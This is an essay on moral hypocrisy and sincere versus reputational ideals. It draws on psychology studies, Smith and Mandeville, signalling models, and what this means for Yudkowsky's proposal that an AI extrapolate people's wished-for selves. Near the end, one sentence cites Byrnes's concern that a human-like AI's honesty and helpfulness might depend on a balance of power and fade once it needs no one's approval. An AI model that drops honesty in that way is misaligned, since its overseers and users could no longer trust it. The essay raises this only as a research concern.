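# Do people mean the ideals they profess? Moral hypocrisy and self-presentation as evidence on the self we say we wish to be

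## Why it matters whether people mean their ideals

A professed ideal is a kind of person that someone says they want to be, such as an honest, generous or fair one. People profess ideals to others and to themselves, and often act otherwise. Psychologists and philosophers study this mismatch mostly under the name of hypocrisy. Few doubt that people fall short of their ideals, but it is harder to settle whether they want to live up to them. An ideal is sincere if a person wants to live by it even when nobody would know or give credit, and reputational if it motivates them only because it earns approval, though the two can look the same from the outside.

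Schwartz and Inbar (2023), in *Is it good to feel bad about littering?*, start with a colleague who told them that he routinely eats meat even though he "knows" it is wrong. Someone in his position may want to be a person who doesn't eat animals, and keep failing. Or he may only want people to think he has scruples about meat, and a rueful confession is a much easier way to achieve that than a change of diet. Both his eating and his confession are consistent with either explanation.

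Observers tend to take the kinder view of people who fall short of their own standards. In the first of Schwartz and Inbar's three studies, 302 Americans read about people who habitually did mildly bad things such as speeding, littering or telling white lies. Some of these people thought the behaviour wrong, some didn't, and for others the description mentioned no belief. Participants judged the behaviour more wrong when the person disapproved of it, yet they rated his moral character higher. A second study linked the higher ratings to what participants inferred about the wrongdoer, namely that he would prefer his better desire to win out over his worse one. These findings are no evidence that the inference is correct. The participants also had an advantage that nobody has in life, because the experimenters told them what the person believed.

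### The self people wish they were

It usually matters little which story is true of a given meat-eater, but it would matter a good deal if someone built a machine to act on people's ideals for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed roughly that in the well-known *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He suggested that an AI far more capable than any human should be given the goal of working out what people would want if they were improved in certain ways, and acting where those wants agree.

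The simplest improvement is knowledge. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A respects his decision, while handing him box B respects what Yudkowsky calls his volition, which is what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky says the AI should also ask what we would want if we thought faster, had grown up further together, and "were more the people we wished we were".

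Yudkowsky illustrates that last clause with Fred, who has decided to murder a man named Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts other people. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can look inside Fred's mind. It finds that Fred wants to kill Steve because he hates him, and that the talk of protecting others is rationalization. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to grow one day into a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI then projects how Fred would change. He would learn that the celestial beings are a myth, but his wish to be free of hatred would get stronger anyway. With his hatred reduced, he would repudiate the murder and be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition, even though Fred has decided to do it.

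The essay distinguishes "human", meaning what people are, from "humane", meaning "that which, being human, we wish we were". An extrapolation should capture both, so it relies heavily on what people wish they were. Yudkowsky remarks that uncertainty about what kind of person to be may affect hundreds or millions of other decisions, and a mistake about it would presumably affect as many.

Fred's example works because it stipulates what is difficult to establish, that he really does hope to stop hating and that this hope survives when he knows more. Suppose Anna tells her friends that she wants to be a generous person, but says it only so that people will like her. She wants to keep her money, and she has no desire to give where nobody would hear of it. A procedure that infers Anna's wished-for self from what she professes will make that self generous, work out what a more generous Anna would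 want, and let those wants override the actual Anna's wish to keep her money. The change may go further, because the more generous Anna will have her own opinion about whom to become next. Whereas the procedure corrected a mistake in the case of the boxes, here it only makes Anna live by a statement that she made for effect and that required no sacrifice.

So the worry, stated precisely, is this: if the wished-for self is partly a display, extrapolation strengthens the display.

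Even if an AI of the kind Yudkowsky imagines had a complete readout of Anna's brain and didn't need to take her word, someone would still have to specify which of her mental states counts as wishing to be a certain kind of person. The readout would show a desire for approval and some thoughts about generosity, probably mixed together. Until such readouts exist, anyone who wants to know whether people mean their ideals has to rely on what they say and do.

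Distrusting every ideal is no safer, because an AI that dismissed Fred's hope as pious talk would have counted the murder as what he wanted. Yudkowsky also considers the possibility that few people wish to be better in the sense his proposal needs. He thinks this is unlikely, but he relies on intuition and calls the reasoning "worthless". He notes that the unkind half of humanity is rarely interviewed for the history books. If only 20% of people cared about being nice, he writes, the extrapolated majority might adopt rules that the 20% would find horrifying, such as letting anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them. He calls this "a real possibility" and declines to rule it out in advance, though he would allow an off switch. Yudkowsky fears that sincere ideals are too rare, but Anna's case suggests that the procedure could also go wrong when nearly everyone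 professes ideals.

### Four explanations of a word–deed gap

Suppose all we know about Anna is that she says she wants to be generous but gives almost nothing away. The gap between her words and actions has at least four possible explanations, and each calls for treating her ideal differently.

Anna may be pretending to value generosity because she wants to be liked. *From Inconsistency to Hypocrisy* (Effron, O'Connor and colleagues, 2018) illustrates pretence with the classic example of Molière's Tartuffe, who feigns piety, wins the trust of a rich man named Orgon, and almost takes his property. If Anna is like Tartuffe, generosity is not part of the self she wishes to be. Her desire to be liked is real and should get whatever weight such desires deserve, but it is no reason to make her more generous.

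Or she may be weak-willed. She wants and intends to give, but has spent the money by the end of the month. Effron and colleagues mention the smoker who preaches against tobacco but is too addicted to quit. The wished-for-self clause suits this case best. Anna's impulse to spend is like Fred's hatred, something she would get rid of if she could, and strengthening the ideal gives her what she wants.

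Self-deception is the awkward case. Anna believes that she wants to be generous, and may believe that she already is. She isn't lying, and she would give the same answer in confidence. The sensible approach is to first let her know more, including about her own motives and record, and then ask again what kind of person she wishes to be. She might drop the ideal with some relief, or feel ashamed and take it up in earnest. If an extrapolation strengthened the ideal first, we would never find out which.

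Finally, a person's ideal may be narrower than its wording. Anna says "generous" but means generous to her family and friends, which she is. William Bennett, a former US education secretary, edited *The Book of Virtues* and was later found to have gambled away $1.4 million in two months. His critics saw him as a hypocrite, but his defenders pointed out, as Effron and colleagues recount, that he had never spoken against gambling in particular. If they were right about what he meant, there was no gap between his ideal and his conduct. We should extrapolate the ideal as the person holds it, even if the words cover more. Otherwise the improved Anna would give her house to strangers, which she never had in mind.

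People have a reason to overstate their ideals. In five studies with 3,080 participants, *When Hypocrisy is Rewarded* compared people who took an absolute stand on honesty ("It is never okay to lie") but failed to uphold it with people who took a more flexible stand and kept to it. The absolutists received more trust and political support and were judged to have better character, even though few people endorse absolute honesty themselves. Stating an ideal in absolute terms is therefore weak evidence that the speaker holds it absolutely.

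These four explanations aren't the only ones. People also change their minds, as *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency* notes in distinguishing hypocrisy from similar behaviour, and sometimes circumstances stop them from doing what they meant to do. Explanations can also combine, so Anna might be half pretending and half weak. But the four are enough to show the difficulty, because her bank statement looks the same under all of them, while the right way to treat her ideal ranges from deleting it to strengthening it.

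### What people count as hypocrisy

Ordinary judgments of hypocrisy don't reliably pick out insincere ideals. Philosophers tend to hold that a mismatch between words and deeds is not enough to make someone a hypocrite. Isserow and Klein give the example of someone who praises the Atkins diet for weeks and then succumbs to a chocolate mud cake. In *Hypocrisy*, Alicke, Gordon and Rose (2013) asked 959 American psychology students whether the people in short scenarios like this one were hypocrites.

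Students were more likely to call someone a hypocrite if he concealed or lied about his behavior, but many did so even when he was open about it. Paul tells people to eat only healthy food but eats fast food several times a month. When he admitted this, 46% of students called him a hypocrite, compared with 84% when he kept quiet about it and 97% when he lied. Likewise, 57% condemned a parent who told his son not to drink or smoke pot and openly said he had done both at the same age, though such a parent may be entirely sincere.

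Respondents excused weakness of will in some cases but not others. Only 12% saw hypocrisy in an anti-drug campaigner who, after long resistance, once took pills for a severe back injury, but 46% did if she became addicted. For a priest who preached against adultery, resisted a married woman's advances for months and then slept with her once, the figure was 83%. Self-deception lowered the figure for a lazy student who criticized other lazy students (from 90% to 74%) but raised it for a man who campaigned against homosexuality while being attracted to men (from 72% to 86%). How closely the words matched the deed also made a large difference. Three quarters called a tattooed parent hypocritical for forbidding his daughter a tattoo, but only 14% did when the parent's own vice was smoking.

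These are yes-or-no verdicts from students at one university, so the exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight. But the pattern indicates that the students were judging something other than sincerity. Effron and colleagues plausibly argue that people first notice that someone's words and deeds don't match, then ask why, and call it hypocrisy if they conclude that the person has claimed an "undeserved moral benefit". This is a reward that only good conduct should earn, such as looking virtuous or having the standing to tell others what to do. The tattooed parent, for example, means what he says, but the students thought he had no right to say it.

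Feeling virtuous is one of these benefits, and it needs no audience. In *Moral Cleansing as Hypocrisy*, O'Connor, Effron and Lucas (2020) ran seven experiments with 3,468 participants to test whether this benefit is enough by itself to make someone seem hypocritical. Most of the experiments described people who did harmful work in public and good deeds in secret. In one, an executive at a firm that helps tobacco companies sell more cigarettes gave time and anonymous donations to a charitable cause. Participants found him more hypocritical when the cause was treating tobacco addiction than when it was treating gambling addiction. Across the studies that made this kind of comparison, the average effect was 0.44 standard deviations, close to what psychologists call a medium effect. Yet nobody in these stories was fooling an audience, and if anything, the executive's secrecy made him look worse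 in public than he was.

The last experiment varied the feeling directly. The head of a company that sells addictive painkillers made an anonymous gift to an art museum. In one version the gift relieved his guilt and he slept well again, in another he felt as bad as before, and in a third the story left out his feelings. Participants rated his hypocrisy 5.3 on a seven-point scale when the guilt lifted, 4.5 when it persisted and 4.8 when the story didn't mention it. They apparently forgave him for trying to feel better but not for succeeding. A person who feels more virtuous than he deserves to can be judged a hypocrite for that alone.

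The experiments measured what observers think of invented characters, so they don't establish that real donors give to feel morally clean. They do raise the possibility that removing the audience isn't enough to identify sincere ideals, because a person who acts well in secret may still be trying to impress themselves.

Judging whether people mean their ideals therefore requires first defining sincerity. The definition "would want it even if nobody knew" needs some care, because the person always knows. What a speaker stands to gain by professing an ideal also matters, since that determines how suspicious to be of the claim. Researchers can test sincerity by asking people whether they want to be more moral, or by separating the wish to be fair from the wish to look fair, as the psychologist Daniel Batson did. They can also compare what people do when watched and unwatched, check whether good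 deeds excuse later bad ones, and confront people with the gap between their ideals and their behavior and offer to bind them to what they profess. The results need adjusting for culture, because the same words and the same lapse don't mean the same thing everywhere. The remaining questions are whether an ideal that fails these tests is still worth something, and how to extrapolate from a person whose ideals are partly meant and partly for show.

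## Deciding what makes an ideal sincere

In the eighteenth century, Bernard Mandeville and Adam Smith disagreed about whether people can want to be good without wanting to be admired, even if only by themselves. Mandeville held that people who do good in secret are still admiring themselves. Smith replied that Mandeville had confused wanting praise with wanting to deserve it.

### Wanting praise and wanting to deserve it

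Smith wrote in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that people want "not only to be loved, but to be lovely", and by "lovely" he meant fit to be loved. He thought they also want both to be praised and to be praiseworthy, which means deserving praise even if nobody gives it. The two desires usually go together. Someone who returns a lost wallet may enjoy both the thanks and being honest. But Smith denies that the love of praiseworthiness comes "altogether" from the love of praise.

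Adam Smith thinks we want praise mostly because we want to deserve it. We start by admiring other people, and admiring someone's courage makes us want to be courageous too. Being called courageous doesn't satisfy that wish unless we believe we really are. To find out, we need to judge our own conduct as we judge other people's, so we imagine how it would look to a well-informed observer with no stake in the matter, whom Smith calls the impartial spectator. We then welcome praise from real people largely because it confirms the judgment we have already imagined.

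Smith's best evidence is how people react to praise they haven't earned. Someone who applauds us for a thing we didn't do, he writes, "applauds not us, but another person". A woman who wears make-up ought to take little pleasure in compliments on her complexion, because they remind her of the complexion underneath. If praise were all we wanted, it wouldn't matter whether we had earned it. Smith admits that some people enjoy unearned praise, such as the liar who entertains the company with adventures he never had, but he thinks only weak and superficial people enjoy it much. He also points to criminals who confess to terrible crimes that nobody would ever have traced to them, because they can't bear to deserve blame even when they have escaped it.

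Smith also argues that people who desired only approval would have learned to fake virtue and hide their vices, so to make them fit for society, nature also had to give them a desire to be what others ought to approve of. This is the weakest part of his case, because it shows only that the second desire would be useful. His observations about unearned praise are better evidence, though a sceptic could say that people dislike such praise because someone might find them out.

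Smith accepts that people want praise for its own sake as well as evidence of merit. He describes a man who bribes all the judges in his lawsuit. If the man had gone to court only to learn whether he was in the right, he would have had no reason to bribe them, but he also wanted to win. Similarly, people sometimes seek praise by unfair means, which they would never do if they valued it only as evidence of merit. Smith says that how far each desire moves a person is often unknown "even to himself", and that onlookers judge this according to their habits of thought or whether they like him.

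### Mandeville on flattery and pride

Mandeville's *The Fable of the Bees* (1714) includes an essay on how people came to value virtue. Rulers wanted their subjects to put the public good ahead of their appetites, but couldn't pay everyone for every sacrifice, so they used praise, which costs nothing. They told people what noble creatures humans are, and divided the species into wretches who chase pleasure and high-minded people who master themselves. The proudest people endured great hardship to count themselves among the high-minded. The others were ashamed to admit they belonged with the wretches, so they hid their failings and praised self-denial as loudly as anyone. Even the worst of them had a reason to preach public spirit, since they benefited when others practised it.

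If Mandeville is right, we should expect nearly everyone to profess ideals and relatively few to live by them. He concedes that his history is a guess, saying only that things happened this way "or at least might have". The economist Robin Hanson holds a similar modern view, that ideals are largely public relations.

Mandeville's example from the nursery is more convincing. A small girl makes her first clumsy curtsy, and the nurse says she does it better than her sister Molly. Molly, who is four years older and curtsies very well, almost cries at the injustice. Then someone whispers to her that the praise is only to please the baby, and that she herself is a woman. Molly, now proud to be in on the secret, joins in the praise, and the baby learns to curtsy much faster than she would have without it. Mandeville concludes that the moral virtues are "the Political Offspring which Flattery begot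 upon Pride".

Mandeville anticipates the objection that some people do good in secret. He replies that many of them act from pity, which he considers a natural weakness rather than a virtue. He sees no merit in saving a baby about to fall into a fire, because watching it fall would have hurt us. A few people do act silently and only from love of goodness, but he argues that even they are rewarded with the pleasure of contemplating their own worth. He takes this pleasure to be as sure a sign of pride as trembling is of fear. The people who judged a painkiller executive more hypocritical when his anonymous gift helped him sleep seem to have thought similarly.

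Smith answers Mandeville in *Of Licentious Systems*, a later chapter of the same book. He accuses him of using the word "vanity" for three different desires: to be honourable, to be honoured for what one has really done, and to be praised on any terms. Smith reserves the word for the last. He thinks the difference also shows in behaviour. People who want only the esteem they have earned are easily satisfied, while vain people are always afraid of being slighted, because they half know that they are asking for more than they deserve.

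Smith grants that the desires resemble one another. Even someone who loves virtue for its own sake likes to think about other people's opinions, though he cares only about the opinions they would hold if they knew all the facts. Smith thinks Mandeville's "great fallacy" was to treat a passion as wholly vicious because it is vicious in some degree or direction. But he concedes that Mandeville's system could not have convinced so many people unless it had "bordered upon the truth".

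Smith seems right about the pleasure of having acted well. If any satisfaction counts as pride, then nothing anyone did could show that they lacked it. The word would no longer distinguish Anna, who talks about generosity so that her friends will like her, from someone who has given secretly for years, so it would be useless for deciding whose ideals to take seriously. Smith's reply doesn't refute the nursery story, though. He shows that the two desires differ in adults, but flattery could still have produced both.

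Mandeville also has a point about some of the people who do good in secret, who may want a flattering picture of themselves more than they want to be good. The bribed judges suggest a way to tell these two motives apart. Someone who only wants to feel generous will bribe the judge in his own head, for instance by remembering every gift and forgetting every refusal, while someone who wants to be generous would want to know if he wasn't. We could ask him to choose between giving money that saves a child and then forgetting it, and keeping the money but vividly and falsely remembering that he gave it. If he picks the real gift, the pleasure he usually takes in his own worth is no reason to doubt him. So when we ask what someone would do if nobody would know, "nobody" should include the person himself, at least as a thought experiment.

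### Four criteria and one donor

Suppose that Ruth says she wants to be a generous person, and gives $2,000 a year to a children's hospital. The hospital sends her a warm letter, puts her name on a board in the lobby and invites her to an annual dinner. She enjoys all of it. Smith's dispute with Mandeville, together with more recent writing on sincerity, suggests four ways to decide whether she means it:

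- her ideal survives when there is no audience;
- she would refuse credit she hadn't earned;
- she endorses the ideal after learning why she holds it;
- she would choose to have it strengthened.

One criterion for sincerity is that a person still holds the ideal without an audience. Suppose Ruth gives a hospital $2,000 when it thanks donors with a dinner, but only $1,200 when it stops thanking them. The other $800 may have been for show, but Adam Smith's remarks about mathematicians and poets suggest another possibility. The mathematicians he knew didn't mind being ignored by the public, because they could be sure their results were correct. Poets can't be sure of their work, so criticism hurts them badly, and Racine stopped writing for the theatre after his *Phèdre* was poorly received. Donors are usually more like the poets, since they rarely see what their money does. Ruth may have given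 less because she had lost her only evidence that the gifts helped. Or the dinner may have helped her do something she already wanted to do, as a running partner helps people who want to get fit. The criterion should therefore apply to what Ruth wants when nobody is watching, and her behaviour is imperfect evidence of that.

A test based on whether someone has an audience can also count insincere people as sincere, because people can perform without one. In an essay on sincerity towards oneself, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a man who goes to live as a monk in the mountains and tells himself that he is seeking the Ultimate. He is really avoiding his mother and the embarrassment of not finding a job, or he just likes the robe and the candles.

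**Refusing undeserved credit.** Now suppose the hospital credits Ruth with another donor's gift of $10,000. Nobody else will ever notice, but she phones to correct the mistake, as Smith's wise man would. Her call is good evidence that her love of praise has limits. It is weaker evidence of generosity, because she may have phoned out of honesty, and plenty of honest people are stingy. A very generous person who loves praise might let the mistake stand. Refusing undeserved credit is therefore direct evidence of an ideal only when the ideal is something like honesty.

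**Endorsement.** Next, Ruth learns that she started giving because her grandfather used to praise her in front of guests for sharing her sweets, and that she gives more in years when she gets a good seat at the dinner. The second fact embarrasses her, but she thinks it over and still wants to be generous, so she meets this criterion.

People do some things unobserved that they would not endorse on this kind of reflection. A man whose parents made him finish every meal may feel guilty about leaving food even when he eats alone, and yet think the rule silly. In *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, the philosopher Daniel Kelly distinguishes internalized norms, which guide behaviour more or less automatically, from avowed norms, which people choose on reflection. The man has internalized a rule that he would never avow. His behaviour meets the no-audience criterion, but he doesn't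 endorse it, so it would be odd to call finishing every meal part of the self he wishes to be.

Endorsement is an imperfect test too. When Molly learned why everyone was praising the baby, she didn't begin to question curtsies or praise, because the person who told her had flattered her. Ruth's calm acceptance of her motives could also be a way of impressing whoever revealed them, or of seeing herself as admirably honest. And a person can recognize a motive and still be driven by it. Carlsmith cites George Orwell, who listed "sheer egoism" among his reasons for writing. Carlsmith admits that he notices the same motive in himself and still gets pulled back in by it.

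Carlsmith also considers people who don't do what they think they should, but who feel real regret and would press a button to strengthen their will. He thinks this restores some, maybe most, of their sincerity. A button for Ruth might make her want to give $6,000 a year and not miss the money. She declines to press it because she thinks $2,000 is about right and would like to take her children on holiday. Her refusal doesn't show that she is pretending, since she already gives the amount her ideal of generosity requires.

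Some pretenders would press the button. If Anna really became generous, her friends would like her just as much, and she could stop worrying that they might discover she was pretending. Her answer can show whether she is sincere only if the offer excludes such side benefits.

Ruth passes the tests of undeserved credit and endorsement, fails the strengthening test, and gets an unclear result when the audience disappears. A weak-willed donor who gives nothing unless somebody reminds him, but would press the button immediately, could have nearly the opposite results, and both he and Ruth may be sincere.

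The best of the four definitions seems to be that an ideal is sincere if the person wants it even when there is no one to impress, including themselves. Refusing credit and endorsing the ideal on reflection are useful evidence of this. Willingness to have the ideal strengthened is instead evidence of how much of it the person wants. An AI that set out to make people "more the people we wished we were" would need to know that too. Otherwise, it could make Ruth, whose ideal of generosity is sincere, much more generous than she wishes to be.

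### Ideals that grow out of a wish for approval

All four criteria concern the person as she is now, but Mandeville's deeper challenge is about where her ideals came from. Two recent writers have described how approval might produce an ideal that people then feel is their own.

In 2020 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about ethics and AI, proposed a model of how social rewards change people's morals. Communities reward members who show more than average of whatever virtue the community prizes, and punish those who show less. Wei Dai suggests that people evolved two ways to respond. In *preference falsification*, someone follows the rewarded value in public and ignores it in private. In *preference alteration*, their values really change in the rewarded direction.

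He thinks we have both falsification and alteration because each has a drawback. Falsification takes mental effort, because the person must keep track of two sets of values. Alteration uses up resources, because someone who has really become generous will give money away even when nobody would have noticed. People differ in how much of each they do. Neither term covers someone who watches a television show only to chat about it with colleagues, and who would stop if the colleagues lost interest. Watching the show is then an ordinary means to an end, though a viewer who also claims to love it is falsifying a preference.

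The model divides a person's altruism among internal factions, such as one for family, one for the nation and one for the whole world. Each faction has a budget, and social reward makes some budgets grow. If the model is right, people won't give more to the global poor just because helping them becomes cheaper, since the budget stays the same. Wei Dai also suggests that guilt is what preference alteration feels like from the inside. He offers no experiments, so the model is best treated as a hypothesis, but it helps describe Ruth's case. Years of praise may have altered her preferences enough that she wants to give $1,200 even when nobody would know, and falsification may account for some or all of the other $800.

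Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who models the brain as a system that learns from rewards, describes a mechanism that could produce such changes. In his *Social drives 1* (2025), "Approval Reward" is the brain's response to being liked and admired by friends and people one looks up to. It could lead to a professed ideal in roughly the following steps.

Suppose Ruth's friends admire generosity. She finds their admiration rewarding, so she learns to do what earns it. Because the brain generalizes, imagining their admiration gives her a fainter version of the same reward. This is so easy that people make a habit of it, and Byrnes guesses that some turn their attention to how they look from outside 10,000 times a day. We sometimes call the resulting pleasure pride. Ruth becomes proud of being generous, and giving seems good to her as an end in itself, even when she isn't thinking about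 her friends.

Approval also affects which desires people regard as their own. Byrnes asks us to imagine someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone outdoors. If his friends admire walkers and think reading is embarrassing, he will say that he wanted to go for a walk but is addicted to a stupid book. Among people who admire the well-read, he will say that he meant to read but was too restless. His two desires may be equally strong in both groups, but he endorses the one that the people around him admire, uses willpower to support it, and would strengthen it if he could change himself.

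Byrnes's imagined admirers, like Smith's impartial spectator, needn't be present or even real. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, an essay on designing AI, Byrnes says that his self-image might draw on the traits of a cartoon character or Jesus, and that he might feel proud when he acts in ways he imagines they would approve of. Unlike Smith's spectator, who is impartial and knows the facts, an idol can be wrong about almost anything. Byrnes also reverses Smith's order of explanation, since he thinks pride in one's virtues grows out of the drive for approval.

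The account is speculative. It relies on groups of neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem that Byrnes hypothesizes, and the 10,000 is only an illustration. He also doesn't derive all of morality from approval. A separate "Sympathy Reward" makes us feel good when people we care about are happy and bad when they suffer. It can motivate us to help, but also to look away, and Byrnes thinks that people often keep looking partly because they enjoy picturing themselves as compassionate. Ruth's wish to be admired may get her to read the hospital's letters, and her sympathy for the children may then make her write a cheque.

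### Whether such an ideal can become sincere

If Ruth's ideal began as a wish for her grandfather's approval, people can reasonably disagree about whether it can now be sincere.

The case against Ruth's sincerity can rest on what keeps her ideal going, so it doesn't need the mistaken premise that things always stay what they were at the start. Byrnes holds that the brain unlearns a desire once it stops predicting some reward. If approval, real or imagined, is the only reward behind Ruth's generosity, then she has always had an audience, even if only in her head, and the ideal would fade without it.

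Worse, Ruth can't settle the matter by reflecting on it. If Byrnes is right, approval shapes what people endorse and how they would choose to change themselves, so her answer to whether she endorses her ideal, or wants more of it, would partly reflect the drive under suspicion. This is a serious problem for any procedure that starts from what people wish they were. The man with the book and the walking shoes would report one ideal self or the other, depending on his friends.

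The case in favour is that a desire can outgrow its original purpose. A girl may practise the piano only to please her mother, and forty years later play every evening in an empty house, no longer for her mother's sake. Kelly describes how this could work for norms. Someone who loves driving fast may keep to a 55 mph limit only because of the police, and speed up as soon as she knows there are none around. But if she internalizes a norm, following it becomes an end in itself, and her motivation depends much less on whether anyone might punish or reward her. Kelly leaves open whether this motivation comes from emotions such as shame or disgust, from desires or a drive to imitate, from more basic feelings, or from a motive peculiar to norms. But he notes that on most of these views the mind reuses older motives and transforms them, so a norm can get its force from them and still be more than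 a means to something else.

The point about reward also applies too broadly. On Byrnes's theory, every lasting desire depends on some reward, including a parent's wish for her child to be happy. If that dependence made a desire insincere, no lasting desire would be sincere, and we would have the same problem as with Mandeville's notion of pride, which nobody can escape.

An ideal that began in a wish for approval seems able to become sincere. If the preference alteration Wei Dai describes has happened, the person now wants the thing itself and will make sacrifices for it even when no one is watching. She would have had different ideals if she had grown up among different people, but the same is true of nearly everyone.

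The argument from origins does show that a sincere ideal may not be very stable. If approval altered Ruth's preferences once, it can alter them again, and ten years among friends who find charity naive might leave her with no wish to be generous. Giving unseen once is a much easier test than keeping an ideal after everyone has stopped admiring it. Even Smith, who trusted the inner judge more than most, wrote that the outcry of real people can shake it, so that we hardly dare to acquit ourselves when everyone else condemns us. Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* lists a related risk for human-like AI, that motives such as honesty and helpfulness may depend on a balance of power. If they do, someone who no longer needed anybody's good opinion might lose ideals that had been sincere.

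Alteration and falsification can also coexist in one person, who may sincerely hold an ideal up to a certain amount and profess the rest for the sake of reputation. At the hospital dinner, Ruth might say that she wants to give everything she can. She sincerely wants to give at least $1,200. Taking her at her word would strengthen both the part she meant and the part she said for the other guests.

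## Working out what a person gains by professing an ideal

Ruth gives up nothing by telling the other guests that she wants to give everything she can. They can't see her bank account, and some of them will like her better for saying it. How much they should believe her depends partly on what she gains by the claim and what she would lose if it turned out to be false.

Economists treat statements like "I want to be generous" as signals. A signal is an act or statement from which observers infer a quality they can't see, and it is reliable when it is harder for people who lack that quality to send. Stingy people can say they want to be generous as easily as anyone else, so the statement is reliable, if at all, mostly because they risk getting caught.

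### A worked example

Suppose Anna doesn't want to be generous but wants her friends to think she does. If they believe her, their goodwill is worth 10 to her, in made-up units. Professing the ideal costs her 1, because she sometimes has to buy a raffle ticket. If they find out she is pretending, she loses 40.

With a 10% chance of exposure, Anna can expect to gain 10 − 1 − (0.1 × 40) = 5, so pretending is worthwhile. With a 30% chance, she can expect 10 − 1 − (0.3 × 40) = −3, so she does better to keep quiet. She breaks even at 22.5%. Someone who means the ideal and lives by it gains 10 − 1 = 9 in either case, since there is nothing to expose.

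Suppose a listener knows that 40 of every 100 people in Anna's town are sincere. If the chance of exposure is 10%, all 100 profess generosity, so the chance that a person professing it is sincere is still 40%. If the chance of exposure is 30%, only the 40 sincere people profess it, so the listener can believe all of them.

The 10% case isn't quite stable, because listeners who know that everyone makes the claim will discount it. Suppose their goodwill is worth 10 when they are certain the claim is true and proportionally less when they aren't. At 40% confidence it is worth 4, and a pretender loses 1 on average. Some pretenders then stop making the claim, which makes the remaining speakers more credible, until 40 sincere people and 40 pretenders are left. The goodwill is now worth 5, and pretenders break even on average. So where people rarely get caught, a profession of generosity raises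 a sensible listener's confidence only from 40% to 50%.

The 30% case has a different problem. Someone who sincerely wants to be generous, but always spends the money by the end of the month, will look just like Anna if her friends learn what she gives. This person faces the same 40 and may keep quiet too. Heavy penalties therefore help us identify who lives up to an ideal, but we wanted to know who sincerely wants to.

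Schaefer and Jeffers built a game-theory model of moral talk in which signals stay honest only if blame is damaging enough (described in University at Buffalo, 2025). Hallman and Spiro (2022), in *A Theory of Hypocrisy*, weigh the desire for esteem against the discomfort of pretending. They find conditions under which the people society most despises behave just like those it most reveres, while everyone else falls short of the norm. Under those conditions, observers should be somewhat suspicious of perfect behaviour.

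### Why good deeds are ambiguous too

A sceptical guest might ignore what Ruth says and look at what she gives. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, explain why that doesn't settle the matter. In their economic model, a person chooses how much to contribute, $a$, so as to maximize

$$(v_a + v_y\,y)\,a \;-\; C(a) \;+\; x\,\big[\gamma_a\,E(v_a \mid a, y) \;-\; \gamma_y\,E(v_y \mid a, y)\big]$$

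In Ruth's case the terms mean the following:

- $a$ is the amount she gives, and $C(a)$ is what giving it costs her.
- $v_a$ is how much she values giving for its own sake.
- $y$ is the material reward she gets for each dollar, such as a better seat at the dinner, and $v_y$ is how much she cares about rewards of that kind.
- $E(v_a \mid a, y)$ is what observers conclude about her generosity once they have seen the gift and know about the reward. $E(v_y \mid a, y)$ is what they conclude about her greed.
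- $\gamma_a$ is how much she wants to look generous, and $\gamma_y$ is how much she wants not to look greedy.
- $x$ is how visible the gift is, which includes how many people hear about it and how long they remember.

The formula adds up three motives: giving for its own sake, for the perks, and for the image. Observers see only the gift, which reflects the total, so they have to guess how much each motive contributed. Two donors who each give $2,000 may have very different motives.

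A gift that comes with a reward is weaker evidence of generosity. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Mellström and Johannesson, who invited 238 people to become blood donors. Among women, 52% agreed without payment, 30% agreed when offered about $7, and 53% agreed when they could give the money to a charity. The corresponding figures for men were 28%, 37% and 33%. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that appearing compassionate, to others and to themselves, matters more to women, so the payment took away more of what they gained by donating. The figures don't establish this interpretation, but someone who cared only about the patients would have had little reason to refuse because of a $7 payment.

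Publicity can spoil an image in much the same way. If the hospital puts donors' names on a bigger board, each donor has more to gain by giving, but visitors will suspect that more of them gave to get their names on it. Bénabou and Tirole calculate that when people differ in how much they care about their image, and gifts are already very visible, the image incentive grows only with the cube root of visibility, so eight times the publicity only doubles the incentive. Suspicion of public giving may be why people particularly admire anonymous donations, which typically make up less than 1% of the total.

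The image motive doesn't require other people, either. Bénabou and Tirole point out that Ruth will remember her gifts more easily than her reasons for them, so she can give now in order to conclude later that she is generous. Mandeville described a similar pleasure in contemplating one's own worth. The mathematics is the same if $x$ stands for the chance that she forgets her reasons.

Bénabou and Tirole also distinguish honour from stigma. Honour is how far above average observers rate someone who contributes, and stigma is how far below average they rate someone who doesn't. The same distinction applies to professing an ideal. If people's commitment to honesty were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the most honest 90% professed it, those who professed it would average 0.55, only 0.05 above the population average. The silent 10% would average 0.05, which is 0.45 below it. Professing honesty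 would then earn little admiration, but people would still have a strong reputational reason to do it, because staying silent would badly damage their reputation. For an ideal that only the most committed 10% profess, such as being willing to give a kidney to a stranger, honour would be 0.45 and stigma only 0.05.

### What people gain by condemning others

People often profess an ideal by criticizing someone who has violated it. Jillian Jordan, Roseanna Sommers, Paul Bloom and David Rand (2017) ran five studies on what this does for the critic's reputation, in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*

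In the first study, 619 participants read conversations about misconduct, such as an athlete taking performance-enhancing drugs or a student cheating on a take-home chemistry exam. They found a character more trustworthy and likeable if he condemned the misconduct, but only when they knew nothing about his own behavior. They used his condemnation in place of evidence about his conduct.

In the second study, condemning the behaviour did more for a character's reputation than stating that he didn't engage in it. One plausible reason is that criticism is a riskier signal than self-praise or compliments, because critics may face retaliation. *Being good to look good* (2022) offers this explanation for a related finding. People who reported a strong moral character and cared about status judged other people's selfishness more harshly, but they didn't judge other people's fairness more favourably.

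The other three studies examined how people judge hypocrites once their behaviour is known. Participants thought less of someone who downloaded music illegally if he had condemned the practice than if he had falsely denied doing it. In the fourth study, the hypocrite admitted that he sometimes did what he condemned. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, participants judged these "honest hypocrites" no worse than people who did the same thing and never criticized anyone. The fifth study tested whether participants simply liked candour by having hypocrites confess to a different but equally serious offence. Participants didn't forgive them, so confession seems to help only when it withdraws the false claim implied by the condemnation.

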